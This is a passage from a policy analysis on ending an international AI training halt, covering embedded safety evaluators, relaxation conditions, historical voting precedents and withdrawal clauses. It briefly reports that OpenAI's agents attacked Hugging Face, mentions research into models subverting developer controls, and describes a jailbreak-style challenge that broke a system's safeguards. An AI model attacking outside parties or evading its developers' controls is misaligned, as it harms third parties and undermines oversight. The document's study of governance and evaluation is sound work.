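METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It disclosed that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. Evaluators who need an invitation to do their work have their own conflict of interest, which a treaty could remove by making access compulsory.

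### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun work on these terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

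Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risk. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can challenge them publicly without revealing what they cover. This is a good way to handle legitimate secrets, because readers learn that something is missing and whether an outsider thinks the omission is justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval before it can publish.

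OpenAI's programme began a month later and is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

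Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over what the assessors could see and whom they could talk to. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview and can withhold information on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. METR's assessment is also narrower than the one it had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

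Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI are mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to use legitimate secrecy to hide a bad result.

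The timing of safety disclosures could matter more in a vote than it does for a company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the same delay applied before a vote on resumption, states might vote before they learned of the flaw.

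A treaty could give outsiders stronger rights, but it would also intensify the dispute over secrets. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details of its computing and training. A rival government would want those details even more than a rival company would. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement, and they expect the United States and China each to verify compliance for itself. Finke adds that the methods for verifying compliance may help little in judging whether it is safe to relax the limits. An inspector can confirm that no illegal training is under way without learning whether a much larger model would be controllable.

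States without expert staff would probably have to rely on a few organisations such as METR, which already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If thirty governments all followed METR's advice, their thirty votes would reflect roughly as much independent judgment as one. The companies currently choose their own evaluators. If a treaty let compute-rich states choose the evaluators, those states could influence other states' votes as well as cast their own.

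### How interested parties could satisfy a relaxation condition

Drafters could try to avoid these disputes by setting a condition that must be met before any limit is raised. As Finke warned in July 2026, interested companies would work to satisfy such a condition whatever its intent, so a good one has to measure the real risk even when people try to game it. That is hard because the conditions that are easiest to verify are generally less accurate. For example, anyone can check whether a fixed date has passed, but the date doesn't measure safety. Progress in safety research is much more relevant but also much easier to dispute.

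A safety test can look precise even though its result depends on who runs it. Finke describes one in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output. They often succeeded on individual cases, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke all ten within five days. If the relaxation condition had required that no tester break all ten cases, the system would have passed with the selected testers and failed with the public. A compute holder that could pick the testers or set their time limit would have a good chance of getting the result it wanted.

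Expert judgment is harder to target than a written condition, and a panel could notice when a developer had met a condition's wording but left the danger in place. But compute holders employ many of the people qualified to serve on such a panel. Finke also expects governments to disagree with a panel about which risks matter and how much caution they deserve. A narrower assignment, such as judging whether researchers had solved a list of agreed problems, would leave less room for that disagreement. But it would also give companies with a stake in the decision a list to work through, even if those problems turned out not to be the important ones.

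Either side could manipulate a count of accidents. Finke warns that someone who wanted to prolong a halt could cause incidents on purpose. A compute holder that wanted to end the halt could look less carefully for incidents or report them slowly. An honest count could also be too low. In July, OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until several days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Even a complete record with no accidents would cover only the models that were legal during the halt, while the vote would be about larger ones.

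## What happened when the most interested states held the votes in other bodies?

States have never voted on whether to end an AI halt, but they have voted on other activities that some of them stood to gain far more from than others. Those votes give some idea of whether a large stake makes a state careful or hasty. Whaling countries could block any cut in the Antarctic whale catch for about twenty years after the Second World War. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, the countries that contribute the most money have the most votes. At the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the floor of the open ocean, a few states with an interest in mining can stop the others from rejecting a mine.

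### Whaling in the Antarctic

The International Whaling Commission first met in 1949 and set a yearly limit on the Antarctic catch. Each member has one vote. A change to the limit needs three-quarters of the votes cast, and a member can exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. In *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, Holt counts both rules among the flaws of the treaty that created the Commission. Whaling countries could block a cut with just over a quarter of the votes, and if they lost they could still object.

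The Commission counted the catch in blue whale units, which whaling companies had devised in the 1930s to compare species by the oil they yielded. One blue whale equaled two fin whales or six sei whales. The first limit was 16,000 units, which a conference had chosen in 1944. Norway had proposed it, while the United States wanted 15,000 and Britain 20,000. The scientists who supported Norway's number did not know how many whales there were, and a Norwegian delegate later admitted that it was slightly too high.

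A limit that is slightly too high does more damage every year. Suppose a whale population can replace 10,000 animals a year and the fleets take 11,000. The population shrinks, so the next year it can replace fewer than 10,000, and the same catch exceeds that number by more. Gulland, in *The Plight of the Whales*, blames this process for the decline of the fin whale and thinks the original excess was perhaps no more than 10%. Better algorithms would loosen a fixed limit on AI training in a similar way.

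The Commission was slow to lower its limit. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling, reports in *Whaling Commission is marking its 70th anniversary* that the limit never fell below 14,500 units in the next decade, despite scientists' concerns. In the 1959/60 season it was 15,000, and the fleets exceeded it by 300. Norway and then the Netherlands left the Commission that year, after the whaling countries failed to agree on national shares of the catch (*International Whaling Commission*, a summary from the time, describes the talks). Both later returned.

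Opponents of a cut argued in those years that nobody had enough evidence to measure the decline. The Commission appointed three scientists, and later a fourth, to settle the question; Gulland was one of the four. They found that the fleets were killing about a third of the whales present each season. Fin whale catches had held steady at around 25,000 a season until 1962, but in 1963/64 they fell to 13,853, within 150 of what the scientists had predicted. Blue whales were close to extinction. Whalers had caught nearly 30,000 in one season thirty years earlier and now found barely a hundred.

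The Commission did lower the limit to 10,000 units for 1963/64, but the fleets could not catch even that many. The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen, whom Holt quotes, observe that every reduction came only after the fleets had failed to reach the old limit.

In 1964 the Commission met at Sandefjord in Norway to consider the scientists' report. According to Gulland, there was little or no argument with the findings. But Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the Soviet Union refused any significant cut, saying their industries were too weak to afford one. All the other members voted for a drastic reduction but fell short of the required three-quarters majority, which four opponents can block whenever fewer than sixteen members vote.

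The following year the scientists advised a limit of 2,500 units for 1965/66. According to a note printed with Gulland's article in the journal *Oryx*, the members settled on 4,500 and promised to accept realistic limits later. The fleets had kept up their catches by turning to the smaller sei whale, and killed about 20,000 of them in 1964/65, around a third of the Antarctic population. The whaling countries had also objected to full protection for the blue whale. Humane Society International, another campaign group, says that the Commission protected the species throughout the Antarctic in 1965, after a season in which 15 expeditions with 172 catcher boats had killed only 20 blue whales.

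The countries that did this had more to lose from a collapse than anyone else. Gulland attributes their votes to the fact that nobody owned a whale until somebody caught it. A company that left a whale in the sea was leaving it for a competitor, and it recorded no loss in its accounts when the population shrank. *Oryx* reports that Japan also needed to earn back its heavy spending on ships, and that it insisted on a high limit partly because the Soviet Union had not agreed to let international observers check its catch. Soviet fleets were secretly killing many more whales than they reported.

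Competition is only part of the explanation. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a sole owner of all the whales might make more money by wiping them out than by preserving them, because whales breed slowly. Suppose the whales are worth £100 million and their population grows by 4% a year, while money in the bank earns 8%. Ignoring the cost of hunting, an owner who catches only the yearly growth earns £4 million a year, while one who kills every whale and banks the proceeds earns £8 million a year. An owner who reasons this way would choose the collapse even with full knowledge of its cost.

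Whaling companies were able to limit their catches when it was profitable. In 1932 the British and Norwegian companies agreed to do so, and catches fell to about a third below the 1930/31 record. Holt says they mainly wanted to raise the price of whale oil, which had slumped because of overproduction, and also wanted to keep other countries out of the business. The companies often described the limits as conservation. The agreement broke down after two seasons, when the consumer goods company Unilever pulled out. Germany and Japan then entered the industry, and by 1937/38 the Antarctic catch had reached 46,000 whales.

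### The whaling moratorium

The balance of votes changed when more countries joined. The Commission grew from about 15 members in the early 1970s to nearly 40 in 1982, and most of the newcomers had no whaling industry. In July 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission* (2024) attributes the decision to declining whale numbers and public pressure. Baird Maritime's *In memoriam*, a hostile account on a shipping website, says that lobbying by campaign groups produced a "loaded membership". The two explanations are compatible. Opening a body to states with no stake in its decisions reduces the power of the interested states, but also gives campaigners and governments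 a reason to recruit members for their votes.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Peru later withdrew its objection, and so did Japan, under American pressure over fishing rights, but Japan continued to kill whales under an exemption for scientific research. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation that allowed it to hunt. Japan left in 2019, after members voted 41 to 27 against allowing commercial whaling again. The moratorium still greatly reduced whaling from its level in the 1960s, when whalers killed almost 700,000 whales, according to an estimate by the Environmental Investigation Agency.

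The moratorium was a halt with a promised review. The International Whaling Commission's Schedule, which contains its binding rules, called for a comprehensive assessment by 1990, after which members would consider catch limits other than zero, but the limit is still zero. Philip Hammond, who chaired the Commission's Scientific Committee, resigned in 1993 because the members had not adopted the method for setting safe catches that his committee had unanimously recommended. Countries without whalers lost nothing by waiting, so they may have kept the ban on some species longer than the danger of extinction required. Many of them also opposed whaling because they thought it cruel, so they would not have considered a longer ban a mistake.

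Antarctic whaling gave clearer warning of danger than AI might. Whalers could see the danger in their own falling catches, and scientists could forecast those catches closely, but a dangerous AI system might give no such warning. The whaling countries also competed for the same animals throughout, whereas a binding halt would stop every state from training. That competition made their votes worse than their shares of the gain and the loss would predict. They took most of the profit from whaling and stood to bear most of the economic loss from its collapse, and in the timing model a state whose share of the gain equals its share of the loss picks the best date for the world.

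### Lending to Greece

Each member of the International Monetary Fund pays a subscription based largely on the size of its economy, and a larger subscription brings more votes. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, Japan and China just over 6% each, Germany 5.3%, and France and Britain 4% each. No member comes close to the 72% that the United States would have if votes were weighted by compute. Loans need only a simple majority, and the Fund's Executive Board usually approves them without a formal vote.

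At the International Monetary Fund, a change in members' subscriptions needs 85% of the votes, so the United States can block it alone and protect its own share of the votes. China, Japan and France could also block it together, with about 16.2%. In 2010 the members agreed to shift votes towards China and other growing economies, but the shift could not take effect until the US Congress approved it in December 2015. A compute-rich state with a similar veto could delay any attempt to reduce its votes on resuming training.

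The usual defence of the Fund's voting system is that creditors guard their money. The members that put in the most lose the most if a borrower fails to repay, so they have a reason to refuse bad loans and insist on conditions. If every country had one vote, likely borrowers could outvote the lenders and give themselves easy terms. The equivalent argument for compute weights is weaker, because a state would get votes for the compute it could use and not, as at the Fund, for the money it puts at risk.

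The defence assumes that creditors have no other stake in a loan. In May 2010 Greece could no longer borrow at rates it could afford. French and German banks held large amounts of Greek debt, and a default could have spread panic to Portugal, Ireland and Spain, so European governments had a great deal to lose. Members of the European Union had about a third of the Fund's votes, and its managing director was French. The euro-area governments and the Fund agreed to lend Greece €110 billion, including €30 billion from the Fund.

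Since 2002 the Fund had allowed loans of this size only to countries whose debt was sustainable with high probability, and its staff could not conclude that Greece's was. Under the rules, Greece's private creditors would probably have had to accept losses first. Instead, the Executive Board created an exemption for crises that might spread to other countries, and approved it together with the loan. Brazil's director warned that the programme might rescue Greece's private creditors, mostly European financial institutions, rather than Greece.

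Takagi, Donovan and colleagues (2016) examined the decision for the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office in *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal*. They found that the Fund had changed its lending rule without its usual careful review, and that the Board's early involvement had been perfunctory. They recommended procedures to leave less room for political intervention in the Fund's technical analysis. The Peterson Institute, an economics research group in Washington, interprets the evaluation's guarded wording as a finding that politics had too much influence on the Fund's decisions. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the Fund, reported in *IMF “rebuked” over role in Troika and its lending to Greece* (2016) that the evaluators also met obstacles in their work.

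In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office's Report* (2016), Christine Lagarde, who by then led the Fund, called the evaluation independent and thorough. She agreed that technical analysis should be independent but denied that the evaluators had shown that political interference occurred. The decision also had a public purpose, since a banking panic in Europe would have hurt countries everywhere. Takagi and colleagues acknowledge that the decision might have been the same if the Board had been involved earlier.

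European governments were also risking mostly their own money, since Europe provided roughly four-fifths of the package. The euro-area states lent €80 billion directly, and the European Union's share of the Fund's €30 billion was about €10 billion. Europe therefore had good reason to care about repayment, and it did. Greece had to accept deep spending cuts. It missed a payment to the Fund in 2015 but had repaid the Fund in full by 2022.

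Greeks bore much of the cost, though Greece had less than 1% of the votes. The creditors were careful about their own risk but much less careful about risks to Greece. Greek output in 2012 was 17% below its 2009 level, compared with the fall of about 5.5% forecast in the programme. Private creditors took losses in 2012, but by then Greece had repaid many of them in full with the official loans. Greece would have suffered a severe recession under any plan, and nobody can say exactly how much reducing its debt earlier would have helped.

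A loan differs from a training run because lenders can estimate their losses and often recover them later. Large creditors also rarely vote on loans that would rescue their own banks, so the conflict in the Greek case was unusual. In a vote on resumption the conflict would be permanent, since the states with the most votes would always be among those that wanted to train. The change to the 2002 rule is also a warning for anyone drafting a relaxation condition, because the body that applied the Fund's written safety condition could also rewrite it when it became inconvenient.

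### Mining the deep seabed

Parts of the Pacific floor are covered in rocks containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Nobody has yet mined them commercially, so the decision to begin resembles a first vote on resumption more than the whaling or lending decisions do. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals beyond national waters are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority decides who may mine them.

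The Authority's Council has 36 members. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* divides most of them into four voting groups, called chambers.

| Chamber | Seats | Likely interest in mining |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers and importers of the metals | 4 | Cheaper and more secure supplies |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | A return on their investment |
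| Large exporters that mine the same metals on land | 4 | Protection from new competition |
| Developing states | 6, plus those that hold any of the 18 regional seats | Varies, but includes a share of the revenue |

When the Council cannot reach consensus, most important decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, and they fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them. Three of the four investors can therefore block something that the other 33 members want. So can three of the four exporters, who usually have the opposite interest. Compute weights, by contrast, would give most of the votes to states on the same side of the question.

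The procedure for approving a mine is much more favourable to mining. A company first submits a plan to the Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 41 experts that decides by simple majority. If the experts recommend the plan, the Council can reject it only with two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority in every chamber. If two of the four investors support the mine, the other 34 of the Council's 36 members cannot reject it, because they lack a majority in the investors' chamber. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days. Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American non-profit, pointed out in a submission to the Authority that the two-thirds and chamber-majority rule came from the 1994 Agreement, not the original Convention.

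If the experts do not recommend a plan, the Council can still approve it, but only under its ordinary voting rule. The experts' recommendation therefore determines which side needs the special majority. A panel that judged whether AI training was safe could have the same power if its approval took effect unless states voted to overturn it.

Another clause lets a single state set a deadline for the mining rules. If a state whose company intends to apply to mine asks the Council to finish the rules, the Council has two years to do so. After that, it must "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application even without rules. Nauru, a Pacific island state, made such a request in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators' Second Briefing Note*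 (2023). States disagree about whether the clause allows them to refuse approval.

Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Council did not finish the mining rules in July 2026 and will resume talks in March 2027. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 46 countries that want a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Large gaps in the science remain, and delegates worry that mining may earn the Authority little money to share. The Convention requires the Council to adopt the rules by consensus, so any member can delay them.

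The delay is a problem even for those who want more evidence. Many companies with exploration contracts have spent much less than planned, which they blame on the missing rules. These companies gather much of the environmental data that would show whether mining is safe. A long AI halt could create the same problem if companies lost interest in paying for safety research that would not lead to a product.

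The United States, the largest economy, never joined the Convention, although the 1994 Agreement met some of the objections of developed countries and offered it a seat on the Council. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an American agency adopted a rule allowing companies to apply for exploration and mining rights together. The next day an American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor.

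Part of that area overlaps with areas that other subsidiaries of the company hold under contracts with the Authority. When the Authority began investigating whether the company was still meeting its obligations, two of the subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In July 2026 the tribunal let the investigation continue but ordered the Authority to respect the subsidiaries' right to a fair process. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) presents this as a victory, while the Authority stressed that the judges had not ruled on the merits. The same month, the Council extended one of the company's exploration contracts for five years.

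In July, the United States told the Authority that it had not yet approved any applications. On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Members of the Authority broadly agreed that mining outside the Convention would be unlawful, but could not agree to ask the tribunal for its opinion on the consequences.

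Investment alone does not explain how states have acted inside the Authority. In July members elected France, Germany and South Korea to investors' seats, yet France has called for a ban on seabed mining and Germany for a precautionary pause. Chile, a major copper exporter that members elected to an exporters' seat, also wants a moratorium. It may well be worried about the ocean, but it would also gain from keeping new suppliers out.

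Seabed mining's doubtful profits make it a weaker test than AI, because investors can support a pause more easily when they would give up little. The harm would also be slower and more local than many of the AI catastrophes that worry researchers, although much of the damage to seabed life could be permanent.

### Did the larger stake produce care or haste?

In most of these decisions, the states with the largest stakes moved faster than the evidence justified. They were careful mainly when caution protected their own finances or when they had little to gain from moving fast.

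| Decision | What the interested side gained by going ahead | Who stood to lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling companies' catch limits, 1932–34 | Little, because more oil meant lower prices | The companies themselves, at once | Restraint for two seasons |
| Antarctic catch limits, 1949–65 | Income every season | All whalers, years later | Haste |
| The Fund's loan to Greece, 2010 | Immediate protection for European banks and the euro | Greeks above all, but also the creditors | Haste in lending, care over repayment |
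| Rules for seabed mining, to 2026 | Doubtful profits, years away | Marine life and exporters on land | Delay |
| American seabed permits, 2025–26 | Minerals and less dependence on rivals | Marine life and the other owners of a common resource | Faster permits, with a decision pending |

The timing of gains and losses seems to matter more than their size. Whaling countries stood to lose an entire industry, but that loss was years away, while each season's income was immediate. When low whale oil prices hurt the industry immediately in 1932, the companies cut their catches. In 2010, European governments could prevent a banking crisis within days, while the damage to Greece built up over years.

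Who bears the loss also matters, but bearing a large share does not guarantee caution. The whaling countries bore most of the economic loss and were still reckless. In 2010, Greece's creditors protected themselves against a loss they would share and left Greece with most of the damage. This suggests that making a compute-rich state bear more of the harm, for example through liability, would help less than the timing model predicts if the state's government looked only a few years ahead.

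Whaling countries used a lack of scientific evidence as an excuse to avoid cutting catches, and some states now use the same excuse to delay seabed mining. But at Sandefjord the whaling countries accepted the scientists' findings and still voted against a significant cut.

The two seabed decisions are the most useful comparison because the Authority's members and the American government have much the same scientific evidence. The Authority needs agreement among states with opposing interests and has approved no mine. The United States can decide alone, wants the minerals for strategic reasons and has moved much faster. American politics and other things also differ, so not all of the Authority's caution can be attributed to its voting rule. Still, the contrast makes it hard to believe that the most powerful state can be relied on to be the most careful.

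These cases cannot show how often large stakes lead to haste, because they stand out partly for how visible the conflict of interest was. States with large stakes have also supported restraint. The United States pressed for the 1987 Montreal Protocol to restrict chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although its companies were among the largest makers of them. The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons for nearly three years from 1958.

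A vote on resuming AI training would share most of the conditions that led to haste, since indebted chip owners would profit early, everyone would share the later loss, and experts disagree about the risk. But the whaling countries had an advantage that supporters of resumption would lack, because high catches continued when a vote on the Antarctic limit failed. The three-quarters rule therefore favoured the whalers. Since 1986 the same rule has protected the moratorium, because whaling countries now need three-quarters of the votes to end it. States that wanted to resume training would be in a similar position to whaling countries today if the halt stayed in force after a failed vote.

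## What changes if the halt expires or a state can leave?

A voting rule can protect a halt only if the halt stays in force when a vote fails. Under an agreement written that way, a state that wanted to resume training would need enough votes to end the halt. If the halt instead expired unless members voted to extend it, that state would only have to keep the others from getting enough votes for an extension. The International Seabed Authority has a default of this kind, under which a mine recommended for approval normally goes ahead if the Authority's Council does nothing for 60 days.

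If a halt expires unless states with two-thirds of the voting weight extend it, any group with more than a third can end it by refusing an extension. The table shows who could end each kind of halt if the United States had 72 votes, China 10 and all other states together 18.

| Quota | Halt lasts until a vote lifts it | Halt lapses unless a vote extends it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | The United States alone | Any group with more than a third of the votes, which has to include the United States |
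| 75% | The United States with any 3 other votes | Any group with more than 25 votes, such as the United States alone |
| 85% | The United States with any 13 other votes | Any group with more than 15 votes, such as the United States alone |

Under a two-thirds rule with these weights, it makes no difference whether the halt expires by default, because the United States can end it alone either way. The default would matter if another formula cut the American weight to 40, because the United States would need 27 more votes to lift a permanent halt but could still end an expiring one alone.

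A higher quota makes a permanent halt harder to end and an expiring halt easier to end. In the timing model, where A has 72 votes, B has 10 and C has 18, an 85% quota keeps a permanent halt in place until year 19.2. If the halt needed frequent renewal, A could end it in year 6.9 at any quota in the table.

The gap between renewal votes also affects when A ends the halt. If A could end it only in year 5 or year 10, it would choose year 5, because waiting until year 10 would leave it slightly worse off. If there were also a vote in year 7, A would extend the halt until then, and the risk of resuming would fall from 3.7% to 2.5%. The two-year extension would spare the world a loss equal to about ten years of the gain from better AI.

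*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that limits on nuclear weapons expired as recently as February 2026. New START, which capped the American and Russian arsenals, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments used the extension, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired without either government having to propose ending the limits.

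### Finke's five-year halt

Finke examines how an agreement to limit AI should end, a question that earlier proposals mostly left open. Finke assumes a cap on training compute, which states would raise step by step. The NATO countries and China have signed, while some states outside the agreement have much less AI capability, but enough to matter. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The signatories expect large economic benefits from AI, but take its dangers about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. They cannot shut down each other's chips, so a great power complies mainly to protect its reputation.

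Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment for precedents. None defined in advance when its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty could end. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before then.

| Agreement | Planned duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until two years after a member gave notice | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
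| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later unlimited | North Korea left in 2003, but many members do not recognise its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Nobody left, but members accuse each other of violations |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1985 and 1987 | Unlimited | Nobody left |
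| START, on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, 1991 | 15 years, with a five-year extension | New START eventually replaced it |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Unlimited | The United States left in 2020, rejoined, and gave notice again in 2025 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Nobody left, but no nuclear-armed state had joined |

Except for North Korea, the states that left were leading powers in the field that the treaty covered. Drafters could not fully prevent withdrawal by omitting a withdrawal clause, because general treaty law sometimes allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this rule might apply if a state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

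Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the halt by four qualities. The most important is accuracy, or how well a condition tracks the real risk. Sovereignty, or how much freedom the condition leaves each state to decide for itself, is second. Verifiability, or whether everyone can tell when states have met the condition, is third, and precedent in earlier treaties is last.

| Condition for relaxing the halt | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
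|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that members agree on later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

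Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets the top grade for accuracy. But nobody yet knows how to define sufficient progress, so Finke recommends working out the definition during the halt.

The halt would last five years. Its members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the halt, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would have to agree on these conditions. If they could not agree by the end of year five, they could extend the halt for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw at any time, on four months' notice, by citing extraordinary events.

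This is modelled on the Vienna Convention, whose members promised to study the ozone problem and agreed on binding cuts two years later, but the AI limits would apply from the start. Finke wants members to approve the conditions because some governments will worry more about AI than others, and an organisation acting alone might make the conditions too lax or too strict.

The right to withdraw is partly a matter of sovereignty. Governments may change their views of AI quickly, and they may refuse to join an agreement they cannot leave, or join and then cheat. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) cites earlier research that similarly argues that an exit clause reassures states that they can leave if others do, while a long notice period discourages sudden, opportunistic departures.

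The other reason is the threat from states outside the agreement. Suppose one of them acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could give four months' notice and be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier survey had longer notice periods. If no outside state could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

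### What a compute-rich state could do with it

If every member has to agree, a compute-rich state could reject any condition stricter than it wanted and then refuse to extend the halt. Other members could refuse too, but a state that wanted a longer halt would gain nothing by refusing. In the timing model, A would rather let the halt lapse in year 5 than accept conditions it expected to delay resumption beyond about year 9. B and C would lose much more than A if training resumed in year 5, so they would have good reason to offer A lenient conditions.

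Finke chose four months' notice for a newcomer that still has to build a data centre, but the United States, as the leader, already has data centres and could start training the day its notice ran out. The need to cite extraordinary events would not stop a determined government either. When President Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, he cited the danger of future missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states.

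Still, an expiry date has advantages. The whaling moratorium has outlasted its 1990 review date by decades, and in the timing model, C would also keep the halt too long. A deadline would force governments to say what they were waiting for, and it might persuade a state that fears being trapped to sign. But in the model, ending the halt too early is the worse mistake.

### How much would leaving have to cost?

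No voting rule can keep a state in the halt if it would rather leave. Compared with resuming in year 6.9, its preferred date, A loses about 2.0 years of world gain by waiting until year 15.0, the best date for the world, and about 3.9 by waiting until C's date. A will stay only if it would lose more by leaving than by waiting. These losses are large. A receives half of the world's gain from better AI, so 2.0 years of world gain is everything A would get in four years.

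Suppose that everyone else resumes training when A leaves. The table shows how long A would stay.

| Cost to A of leaving, in years of world gain | Latest resumption date A accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | Year 6.9 |
| 0.5 | Year 10.5 |
| 1.0 | Year 12.2 |
| 2.0 | Year 15.0 |
| 3.9 | Year 19.2 |

Even a modest penalty of 0.5 keeps A in the halt for more than three years past its preferred date, because a short delay beyond that date does A very little harm.

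A benefits from the halt when it begins, because resuming immediately would carry a 10% risk. At that point A would even accept C's date if the alternative were no halt. Before the end of the second year, though, A would rather resume than wait until year 15, and its temptation to resume is strongest in year 6.9. Drafters should therefore settle at the start how leaving will be penalized, while A still has a reason to accept penalties, although A might hold out for an agreement without them.

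Fear of starting a race could be enough to keep A in the halt, but only if A's government believes that a race would follow its departure. A bears a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, so each extra percentage point of risk lowers its expected payoff by 1.0 years of world gain. If A believed that leaving would raise the risk from 2.5% to 4.5%, it would stay until year 15.

Other states could also stop supplying A with the Dutch machines, Taiwanese manufacturing and Korean memory that advanced chips require. If this halved A's gain from AI for eight years, A would lose 2.0 years of world gain. But A could still use the chips it already had, and the embargo would also hurt the exporting states.

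The draft by Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment within that time. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, it would still face "protective actions" such as sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. These threats might deter a small state, but it is hard to imagine anyone bombing American data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

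Some optional measures would depend less on other states' willingness to confront a great power. American and Chinese officials could install switches in data centres that let each country permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working. Governments could also move important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. Each measure could do serious harm to a departing state because it would disrupt existing AI services as well as new training runs. For the same reason, a government might refuse to give a rival that power.

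A notice period does little to delay a state that plans ahead. With 12 months' notice, A could announce its departure in year 5.9 and leave on its preferred date. A long delay can still help if the government changes in the meantime. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the exit rules delayed its departure until November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The country rejoined 107 days later.

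### How nuclear testing restarted

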